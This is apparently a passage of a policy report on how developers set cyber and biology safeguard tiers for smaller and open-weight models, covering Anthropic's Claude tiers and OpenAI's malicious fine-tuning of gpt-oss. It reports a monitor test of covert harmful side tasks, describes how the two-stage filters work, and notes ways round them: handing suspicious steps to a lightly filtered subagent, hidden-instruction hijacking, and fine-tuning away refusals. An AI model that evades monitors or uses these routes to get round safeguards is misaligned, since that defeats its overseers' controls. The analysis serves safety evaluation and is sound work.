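Haiku 5.5 has lighter cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other recent models. Users can do more defensive work with it than with Sonnet 5.5, but its filters still block penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Haiku 5.5 is more capable at hacking than Haiku 4.5 and has stricter safeguards.

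In biology, Haiku 5.5 has the same safeguards as several larger models. Anthropic treats it as meeting CB-1, the threshold for significantly helping someone with basic training to make a known weapon. On four automated tests related to that threshold, it scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5 and lower than Opus 5. Both models already had the CB-1 safeguards, so Anthropic applied those safeguards to Haiku 5.5 too.

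| Model | Multi-stage cyber challenges completed | Cyber safeguards | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | Lighter than its siblings' | Filters against help with weapons, as for Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% | Stricter than Haiku 5.5's | Filters against help with weapons, as for Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | Stricter than Haiku 5.5's | The same kind of filters, plus limits on research that could serve good or harmful ends |

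This pattern mostly reflects how far apart the models are in each field. Haiku 5.5 is far behind the other models in its family in hacking, but models of quite different sizes get similar scores on the CB-1 tests. Sonnet 5.5, for instance, scored close to Opus 5.5 on three of them. Loosening safeguards by the same amount in both fields because Haiku 5.5 is small would have given it the wrong safeguards in at least one of them.

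Placing a model between two others works only if ability in biology can be measured on roughly a single scale, and Haiku 5.5's results don't fit one perfectly. It predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model overall. Anthropic discounted this result because Haiku 5.5 struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to carry out longer, open-ended research. This judgement is reasonable but rests on automated tests. Anthropic ran no trials with experts or other participants because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier.

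General ability would have been a poor guide for Sonnet 5.5 as well. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, Sonnet 5.5 got 167.93 and Opus 5.5 got 169.12, a difference too small to mean much. Yet Anthropic didn't apply the broader research limits it put on Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5. It estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well behind Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new weapons, again because the model struggled with long, open-ended tasks.

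The three models are much more alike in how often they refuse. Without the cyber filters, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. Most of the difference in protection therefore comes from the filters around the models rather than from their refusal training.

### Claude Opus 5 and inherited thresholds

Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5, released in July, on cybersecurity tasks. If a developer could choose safeguards based only on how a model was trained, Opus 5 would have been a good candidate for light ones.

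Its test results suggested the opposite. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. A complete exploit lets the attacker run any code. Anthropic gave each model five attempts per flaw in each of two versions of the test, one of which prompted the model to keep trying when it stopped early. That makes 410 runs per model, the same number Help Net Security gives for Haiku 5.5 in what appears to be the same test.

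| Model | Complete exploits in 410 runs | Cyber safeguards for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 132 | Ordinary users get Fable 5, the same model with strict filters |
| Opus 5 | 99 | Like Fable 5's, but users may look for flaws in source code |
| Haiku 5.5 | 4 | Lighter than those of other recent models |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | Lighter than Fable 5's |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | Similar to Opus 4.8's |

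Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits without targeted training, up from its predecessor's 2, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in ability. Because of this increase, Anthropic gave Opus 5 almost the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. The exception is that Opus 5 can search source code for flaws, which helps programmers secure their own software. Its filters still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often need.

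Leaving a subject out of training probably has some effect. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi suggests this partly explains why the model lags in hacking and biology while matching Fable 5 on many practical tasks. But the effect was too small to justify lighter safeguards, and nobody could have known that before testing the model.

Anthropic used test results more cautiously with Sonnet 5. The model produced no complete exploits, but Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are both better at hacking. In effect, Anthropic put Sonnet 5 in the nearest existing group instead of designing lighter safeguards.

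For biological weapons, Opus 5 inherited a threshold from weaker models. Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model meets CB-1. It had already treated Sonnet 4.6 as meeting it, as a precaution, and Opus 5 is more capable, so it treated Opus 5 the same way. Write R for the older model's ability, N for the new model's and T for the threshold:

if N ≥ R, and the developer treats R as at least T, then it treats N as at least T

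This comparison is the reverse of the one that let Haiku 4.5 into a lower tier. It doesn't depend on a shared architecture, since it would apply equally to a rival's model with the same scores. Its weakness is that it never resolves the doubt about Sonnet 4.6, so every later model that matches Sonnet 4.6 gets the stricter safeguards even if Sonnet 4.6 was harmless. Anthropic replies that resolving the doubt matters less once the safeguards are in place. That is fair for a large model that would need them anyway, but less so for a small one that gets them only because an older model was hard to classify.

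### A thin comparison with lasting effects

Anthropic used Mythos 5 as an upper limit to decide whether Opus 5 met CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to create new weapons. Mythos 5 had not met the threshold, so Opus 5 wouldn't either if it was weaker than Mythos 5. But the automated tests didn't show that Opus 5 was weaker. It scored 0.59 on a virology exam with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also did slightly better than Mythos 5 at predicting and designing RNA sequences in a two-hour task.

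Anthropic relied on other evidence to rank Mythos 5 higher. When the models received graded reports of earlier attempts at the RNA task and had up to 24 hours to improve on them, Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on all but one measure. Anthropic also gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design, on its own, 30 proteins that would bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs on one attempt and nothing on the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

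Three runs are weak evidence. If the two models were equally reliable and exactly one run succeeded, there would still be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. It also held no expert sessions or trials with participants for Opus 5, reasoning that the model didn't go beyond Mythos 5, though those tests would have been the best way to check that assumption.

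Because of this ranking, Mythos 5 has expanded safeguards that restrict research with both good and harmful uses, while Opus 5 has only the narrower set that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later gave the same narrower set to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, whose abilities in this area it judged similar to or below those of Opus 5. If it underestimated Opus 5, it may have under-protected all three. The earlier worry about chains of comparisons applies here, even though Anthropic tested each model.

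### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Businesses can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. According to Anthropic, Claude Security is available to any business with an Enterprise subscription.

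The filters work in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking. A separate model then examines the flagged conversation and helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not report separate results for Fable 5.1.

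An ordinary user therefore gets about as much help with hacking from Fable 5.1 as from a model that produced 2 complete exploits, even though Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Anthropic's strongest model at hacking at the time. That help is still substantial. CyberScoop likewise called the abilities that remained in Fable 5, which used the same fallback, impressive though not unique.

Anthropic's risk tiers explain little of the difference in safeguards. Its framework for complying with the EU's Code of Practice and California's law has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods but needs people to carry out large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations on its own and invent new attacks. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though it thinks the model is getting closer to Tier 2. It still chose filters for Fable 5.1 that trigger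 more readily than those on Opus 5, and accepts that they will block some harmless work. The tier sets the minimum safeguards, and Anthropic adds more when test results are worrying.

Access rules can differ between products built on the same weights, but some protections have to apply to the weights themselves. A thief who copied the model file would bypass both Fable's filters and Mythos' vetting, so both products need the same security against theft. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that this security is still only at the ASL-3 level. Capability tests also have to assess the underlying model, so Anthropic ran them on the Mythos configuration to avoid measuring its filters instead.

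Filters also work only where the developer installs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in coverage. The models were nominally in the right tier, but the contractors' platforms lacked the safeguards that justified releasing the models. A developer that relies on filters has to check every route to the model, including those for its own staff and suppliers. Neither the filters nor these checks work for an open-weight model.

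### Covering weaker models in one risk report

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model and, periodically, a risk report covering all its models. The August 2026 risk report covers the situation as of 15 July, when Anthropic's strongest model was Model 2, an internal model it doesn't plan to release. The report's argument about misalignment (harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend) focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Opus 5 came out nine days after the cut-off date, so Anthropic used the Opus 5 system card to explain why the model did not change the overall assessment.

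If the strongest model is safe enough, weaker ones trained in a similar way should be too, so developers don't have to repeat the argument for each one. Anthropic has not always applied a report so broadly. It applied Anthropic (2025), a pilot risk report on an earlier generation, to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

The argument depends on the assessment of the strongest model. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research with catastrophic results was low enough. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises a staff survey for its sample size and question framing. Such a flaw weakens the case for every model the report covers, though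 much less for a model far less capable than the strongest.

The most capable models are also getting harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in ability. Evaluators can still show that Haiku 5.5 is much weaker than Opus 5.5, but if they are less sure how far Opus 5.5 is from the threshold, the comparison reveals less about where Haiku 5.5 stands.

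Lower capability is a less complete defence against misalignment, since Anthropic acknowledges that a weaker model can still act in ways its developer did not intend. In August, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", and it applied the new estimate to later models, including Haiku 5.5. It also tested whether Haiku 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task. On one test, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. Starting from a shared estimate and then testing the individual model suits the evidence that related models can share tendencies without sharing abilities.

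Hacking is not among the report's main threats, which thezvi finds odd. Cyber safeguards therefore depend mainly on tests of each model and on Anthropic's judgement. thezvi also expects frontier developers to apply their thresholds loosely, ignoring a crossed threshold when it seems harmless and acting on an obvious danger that falls short of the written rule. Separate tiers for each model and field give a developer more chances to do either.

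### Separate tiers or one tier for the family

OpenAI also rates each model separately in each field, but its results were different. It rated GPT-6.2 Sol below Astra only in AI self-improvement. Giving Sol a lower tier because it was the cheaper model would have been a serious mistake, and a more dangerous one than giving Haiku 5.5 the hacking safeguards of Opus 5.5.

The main argument for separate tiers is that needless restrictions make models less useful to users. A model that completes 3% of difficult cyber operations adds little to an attacker's abilities, but it can still help a defender with routine tasks. Testing such a model separately also needn't take much effort, as Anthropic's use of automated tests for Haiku 5.5 shows.

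The main argument for one tier is that tests can be wrong. Let p be the chance that the smaller model really needs the stricter safeguards, H the harm to expect if it doesn't get them, and C the cost to users if it gets them unnecessarily. Lighter safeguards are better when:

p × H < (1 − p) × C

Suppose H is 50 times C. At p = 1%, the left side is 0.5C and the right side 0.99C, so lighter safeguards are better. At p = 5%, the left side is 2.5C and the right side 0.95C, so the developer should keep the strict safeguards. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large gap in test scores matters so much. H is smaller for a closed model because its developer can still correct a mistake.

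Anthropic's choices mostly fit this reasoning. The filters that block help with known weapons inconvenience ordinary users little, and the company can't rule out that Haiku 5.5 needs them, so using them across the family is sensible. The broader limits on biology research hinder scientists much more, which is a good reason to apply them only to the strongest models. In hacking, Haiku 5.5 is so far behind the strongest models that a family-wide precaution would mostly hurt defenders.

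A low score for one attempt can be misleading, however, when attempts are cheap. Haiku 5.5 produced 4 exploits in 410 runs and Opus 5 produced 99, which is 1% against 24%. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker could match one run of Opus 5 with about 28 runs of Haiku 5.5:

1 − (1 − 4/410)^28 ≈ 0.24

Anthropic charges 90% less per token for Haiku 5.5 than for Haiku 4.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so 28 runs may not cost much. But the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success, and all four successes could have come from one easy flaw. On Anthropic's servers, the filters could also detect any of the 28 attempts.

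Agent systems are a stronger reason for caution. Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 can plan a coding job and hand parts of it to Haiku 5.5 as a subagent. An attacker could disguise the plan as ordinary engineering and leave the suspicious steps to Haiku 5.5, which has lighter filters. With this guidance, the smaller model might also do better than it did when tested alone, as the Delphi models did when they were given part of a solution.

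In a system that combines models of different sizes, the smaller model can be the easiest part to hijack. In a hidden-instruction test by Gray Swan and two government institutes, run without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. If ten subagents each faced up to 15 such attempts, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would be hijacked would be about 52% for Haiku 5.5 and 10% for Opus 5.5.

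A developer could address these problems without giving every model in a family the same safeguards all the time. It could keep the lighter filters when people use the small model by itself, and apply the strictest model's filters when several models work on one job. It would also have to test the small model with a stronger one directing it, since the small model's score of 3.3% on its own doesn't measure what the two can do together.

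## Testing open-weight models for what others could make of them

Anthropic can give Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 different filters because both models run on servers it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control, and users can switch off any filters that came with the download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A developer that is unsure which tier a model belongs in can delay releasing the weights.

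The model's trained refusals are included in the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that people can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that since OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared. People can also weaken refusals by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data did so. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected model, the old one stays in circulation.

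### Which version to classify

Testing the model exactly as released therefore measures the wrong thing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, make this criticism of earlier releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, whose developers estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. An assessor needs to know about the most capable version that other people could plausibly make:

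worst case = highest ability of any version that someone with budget B could make from the weights

The budget needs an upper limit, because an attacker with unlimited money could train a frontier model from scratch without the published weights. The relevant attackers are those who could afford to adapt the model but not to build it.

Testers have reason to assume a well-resourced attacker even in biology, where the main fear is a novice. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's own, and they argue that these groups interact. A professional team can alter the model once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The model developer cannot limit access to only some of these groups.

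### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI tried to measure this worst case before it released gpt-oss, using a method that Wallace and colleagues at the company call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss as this attacker might, using OpenAI's best internal training methods, and kept the resulting models private.

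The tests covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third field in the company's framework, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level there and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, search the web, and answer specialist questions. They gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. They mainly compared the trained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals and gave it a browser, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking it. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers, without a browser or any further training.

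The four main tests were a multiple-choice exam on hands-on knowledge that rarely appears in print, long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and two sets of questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Of those two sets, ProtocolQA uses published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

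| Model (scores in %) | Hands-on knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Without refusals | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Without refusals, with browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Fully adapted | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
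| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, without refusals, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The original model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. A developer that reported only this score would have missed an ability well above the human baseline.

The fully adapted model scored below o3 on all four tests. According to the paper's text, it scored one point above o3 on hands-on knowledge, but the paper's chart shows it 1.2 points below, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the same 1.2-point gap. On the two troubleshooting tests, o3 led clearly, and no model matched the experts.

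Outside tests were a little less reassuring. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more exams with OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues report that the adapted model did about as well as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio still found that it was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string of text. They held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. On these, the adapted model scored slightly higher than the original, though within the margin of error, and three points lower than o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an entire attack, every model scored zero without hints.

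The extra training did so little partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, leaving no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security.

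The researchers also asked whether an attacker could make up the difference by trying again and again. The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumes that each try is independent. They used a version that allows for tries failing in the same way:

chance of success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^a)

If a is 1, this is the earlier formula. If a is 0.5, a hundred tries count as only ten independent ones. They fitted the curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching downloaded source code for flaws, but an intruder who made hundreds of attempts on a live system would risk being noticed.

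OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field. The company also argued that existing open models were nearly as capable in biology.

OpenAI was in effect using o3 as a reference model, so its conclusion depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold. o3 was well below it in hacking, which left more room for error than in biology. METR describes o3 as close to High in biology, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. A modest underestimate of gpt-oss's biology capabilities could therefore have changed the conclusion.

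### The smaller gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released a second, smaller model at the same time but reported no worst-case test for it. Wallace and colleagues say only that they concentrated on the more capable of the two. In effect, OpenAI relied on the larger model's result for both.

The two models have the same kinds of layers and the same width, and OpenAI describes one set of training methods for both. The larger has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, and the smaller has 24 layers and 20.9 billion. Despite their similar design, the larger model's result doesn't settle the matter for the smaller one, because the OpenAI model card shows that the gap in their performance depends heavily on the subject.

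| Test (scores in %) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, with tools (AIME 2025) | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| Recalling obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 16.8 | 6.7 |

The smaller model knows much less than the larger one but codes almost as well. In biology, where knowledge matters a great deal, it is reasonable to assume that the smaller model's worst case is less dangerous. The assumption is weaker for hacking, because there is little sign that the smaller model is less capable there. This probably made no difference in 2025, since the larger model failed every simulated network. But if two stronger models had similar coding ability and one was near the threshold, I would not expect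 an assessor to accept the larger model's result as a substitute for testing the smaller one. Running the adapted small model on the same hacking challenges would have tested the assumption with little extra work.

The smaller model is also easier to run. It needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have, while the larger one needs a chip with 80 gigabytes.

Neither model would have needed such a test under a compute threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger model. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that is roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The smaller model took a little over a tenth as many chip-hours.

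### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for outside reviews of its method. METR published its own account. OpenAI wanted only recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and they had to be ones it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not judge the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The draft paper METR read at the start described results for o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had rehearsed the method, rather than for gpt-oss.

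METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because whether a model counted as High seemed to depend largely on that test. OpenAI was then using four biology tests, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of them except ProtocolQA.

OpenAI made several changes in response to its reviewers. It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores, and ran every model again. It added the training data on faulty protocols and created TroubleshootingBench as a second, uncontaminated test of the same skill. It described its imagined attacker more precisely and separated failures due to refusal from those due to lack of ability. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight because METR considered one of the six urgent ones only partly addressed.

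That one asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that the rating is a holistic judgement, and later said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check the adapted model's score of 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but they can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

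A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, which gives the adapted model's score a standard error of about

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 108) ≈ 0.043

or 4 points. The gap to the expert baseline is 26 points, far too large to be luck. On TroubleshootingBench there are only 52 questions, the standard error could be as much as 6 points, and the gap is 11. If OpenAI's threshold is the expert score on ProtocolQA, the finding is secure. If it is somewhat lower, or if the newer test decides, there is more room for doubt.

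METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR made one substantial edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison with the confidential draft, and reports that its conclusions did not change.

METR also noted a case that the imagined-attacker scenario doesn't cover. A biology start-up with more money than that attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone else could then adapt those weights for harm without having to pay for the extensive retraining.

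### How a result ages

OpenAI's result describes what its own researchers could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The weights have not changed since, but tools and training methods have improved. In the worst-case formula, each improvement adds to the versions that a given budget can produce without removing any, so the worst case can rise but not fall.

The test also didn't set a true upper limit on what others could make of the model. The researchers measured only the few versions they made, and somebody else might make a better one. They argued that an attacker would be unlikely to do better because OpenAI's training methods were among the best in the world. That was a good argument at the time, but it gets weaker as those methods spread.

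Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and had gaps. They also acknowledge that they used simple agent software, although other researchers had got better results by splitting hacking tasks among several agents, and that they did not train the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The hacking result looks especially likely to become outdated, because better software around a model can partly correct failures such as bad time management and clumsy tool use without changing the weights.

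Suppose better tools and methods add five points a year to the scores people can get from the same weights. At that invented rate, the adapted model would reach the expert baseline on ProtocolQA after about five years and on TroubleshootingBench after about two. The developer of a closed model could test it again each year and tighten the filters when necessary. The developer of an open model has to allow for those years of improvement before release, because it can do little afterwards.

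This is one reason to demand a wider margin for open models. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend lower capability thresholds, but don't specify how much lower. They would make a single judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the worst-case version can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

Old results for any single model mostly stop mattering once a stronger open model is available, because an attacker will choose the newest and strongest one instead of improving an old one. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together take open models to High or Critical without any one of them looking like a large step. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

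Repeating the worst-case test on an old model with current methods is still useful. The developer can't withdraw the weights, but it can warn the sites that host them and the companies that synthesise DNA, and it will know more before it releases the next model in the family.

### What other developers do

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for what they call proportional evaluation and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

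The computation required is probably part of the explanation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that tests that alter a model are hard to run on many models because fine-tuning takes so much computation. A developer with six sizes in a family therefore has an incentive to test one and extend the result to the others. That can be sensible, provided the developer tests the most capable model and checks the fields in which a smaller one comes close to it.

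Weak outside pressure is another likely reason. Özcan and colleagues note that developers alone decide whether to publish weights, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

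Chinese developers have started to publish more. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* listed GLM-4.6, from Z.AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family as fully released with no safeguards designed to resist tampering. A year later, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, jointly wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. In it, they ask developers to fine-tune their own models adversarially before release and treat this as a necessary step.

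The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is green if its risks remain broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and its developer can publish the weights. The developer of a yellow model should release it in stages or give access only to vetted people. The developer of a red model should suspend the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the model's potential for misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Stages like these give defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to change its mind. But the model still needs to be green once the weights are out, and Tse and colleagues report no scores that would let a reader judge whether GLM-5.3 was.

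*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, from the American chip company Nvidia, emphasises a different kind of testing. It argues that open weights let a broad community examine a model, find its weaknesses and build protections. This is a benefit, and outside researchers can do things with open weights that no closed model allows. But most of this work happens after publication, which is too late to keep a dangerous model from being released, though it can still improve the next model and the defences around the current one.

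### Filtering the training data

Since refusals and filters don't survive release, a developer that wants an open model in a lower tier has to make the model itself less capable of harm. The most direct way is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't be made to reveal what it never learned. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to teach them the dangerous material far better than models whose developers had tried to fix them after training, and they did equally well on unrelated tasks.

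The alternative, removing knowledge from a finished model, has a poor record. Tse and colleagues report that methods for doing this tend to hide the knowledge instead, and that researchers have undone some of the best with as few as ten training examples.

OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering achieves little. It removed documents about biological and other weapons from the training data for gpt-oss and, separately, cut several biology datasets to about half their size. It had not made those cuts for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse, expecting o4-mini to do better in biology. It didn't, so halving the data had no clear effect. This is not very surprising, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred after the cut. The comparison is little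 evidence about thorough filtering, and the two models may differ in other ways.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss scored 67.0% on hands-on biological knowledge from memory and 75.4% with a web browser. The extra training in biology then added only 0.3 points. A filtered model can use a browser too, so an assessor should test it with search tools and relevant documents at hand.

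If a closed sibling model trained on unfiltered data generates part of a small model's training text, that text can reintroduce dangerous knowledge that the developer filtered out of the rest. The developer should apply the same filter to the generated text. The letter-counting experiments suggest that even this may not remove everything if the small model began as a copy of the sibling.

Filtering is much harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and lose little that most customers want. But hacking largely requires the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails, and using tools over many steps. A developer could remove every document about exploits and still have a model that works them out from its knowledge of software. Two results described earlier support this. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on hacking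 challenges barely improved it, which suggests that its general skills were the limit, and Claude Opus 5 became good at writing exploits without deliberate training in cybersecurity. Filtering out hacking ability might therefore also remove much of the programming ability that makes a model worth releasing.

It might eventually help to confine selected abilities to separate parts of the network during training and withhold those parts at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. For now, filtering can justify a lower tier in biology if the filtered model passes a worst-case test, but it can't be expected to do much for cybersecurity.

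### When a small open model needs a higher tier than its closed sibling

Let S be the worst-case ability of the small open model, L the help that an unvetted user can get from the larger closed model through its safeguards, and T the threshold for dangerous ability. The small model needs stricter treatment than its more capable sibling when:

S ≥ T and L < T

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a convenient example, though Anthropic has not published its weights. Anthropic treats the model as meeting CB-1 and relies on filters to stop it from helping with biological weapons. Publishing the weights would remove those filters, while the more capable Opus 5.5 would still have its own. The smaller model would then be the more dangerous of the two in biology, so by its own reasoning Anthropic would have to keep the weights private.

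The answer would probably be different for hacking, because Haiku 5.5 is so much weaker at it. Unless a worst-case test raised its scores dramatically, S would stay far below any threshold at which a model can run serious attacks, and the sibling's skill at hacking would be no reason to treat the small model more strictly.

Tse and colleagues would handle such cases by lowering T for open models. It seems clearer to leave T alone, since a novice who can build a weapon is equally dangerous whichever model helped, and to add a margin to S for better tools and future methods. Both approaches make the rules for open models stricter, but adding to S also requires the developer to state how much improvement it expects, so others can later check whether it was right.

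Most small models will fall well short of the threshold even with a margin. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The dangerous ability exposed by removing the safeguards increased with model size. But size is a weaker guide now than it was for those families, as the coding scores of gpt-oss-20b show, and an assessor who relied on it would be most likely to misjudge a model's hacking ability.

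When a small model shares its architecture with a dangerous closed model, the developer therefore has good reason to test the small model and withhold its weights until the results are in. Once a thorough worst-case test has put the small model well below the threshold, the shared architecture no longer justifies keeping it in the higher tier. If the larger model has itself passed such a test, as gpt-oss-120b did, the developer can reasonably skip the test for the smaller one in any field where it is clearly weaker.

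## Comparing an open release with what is already available

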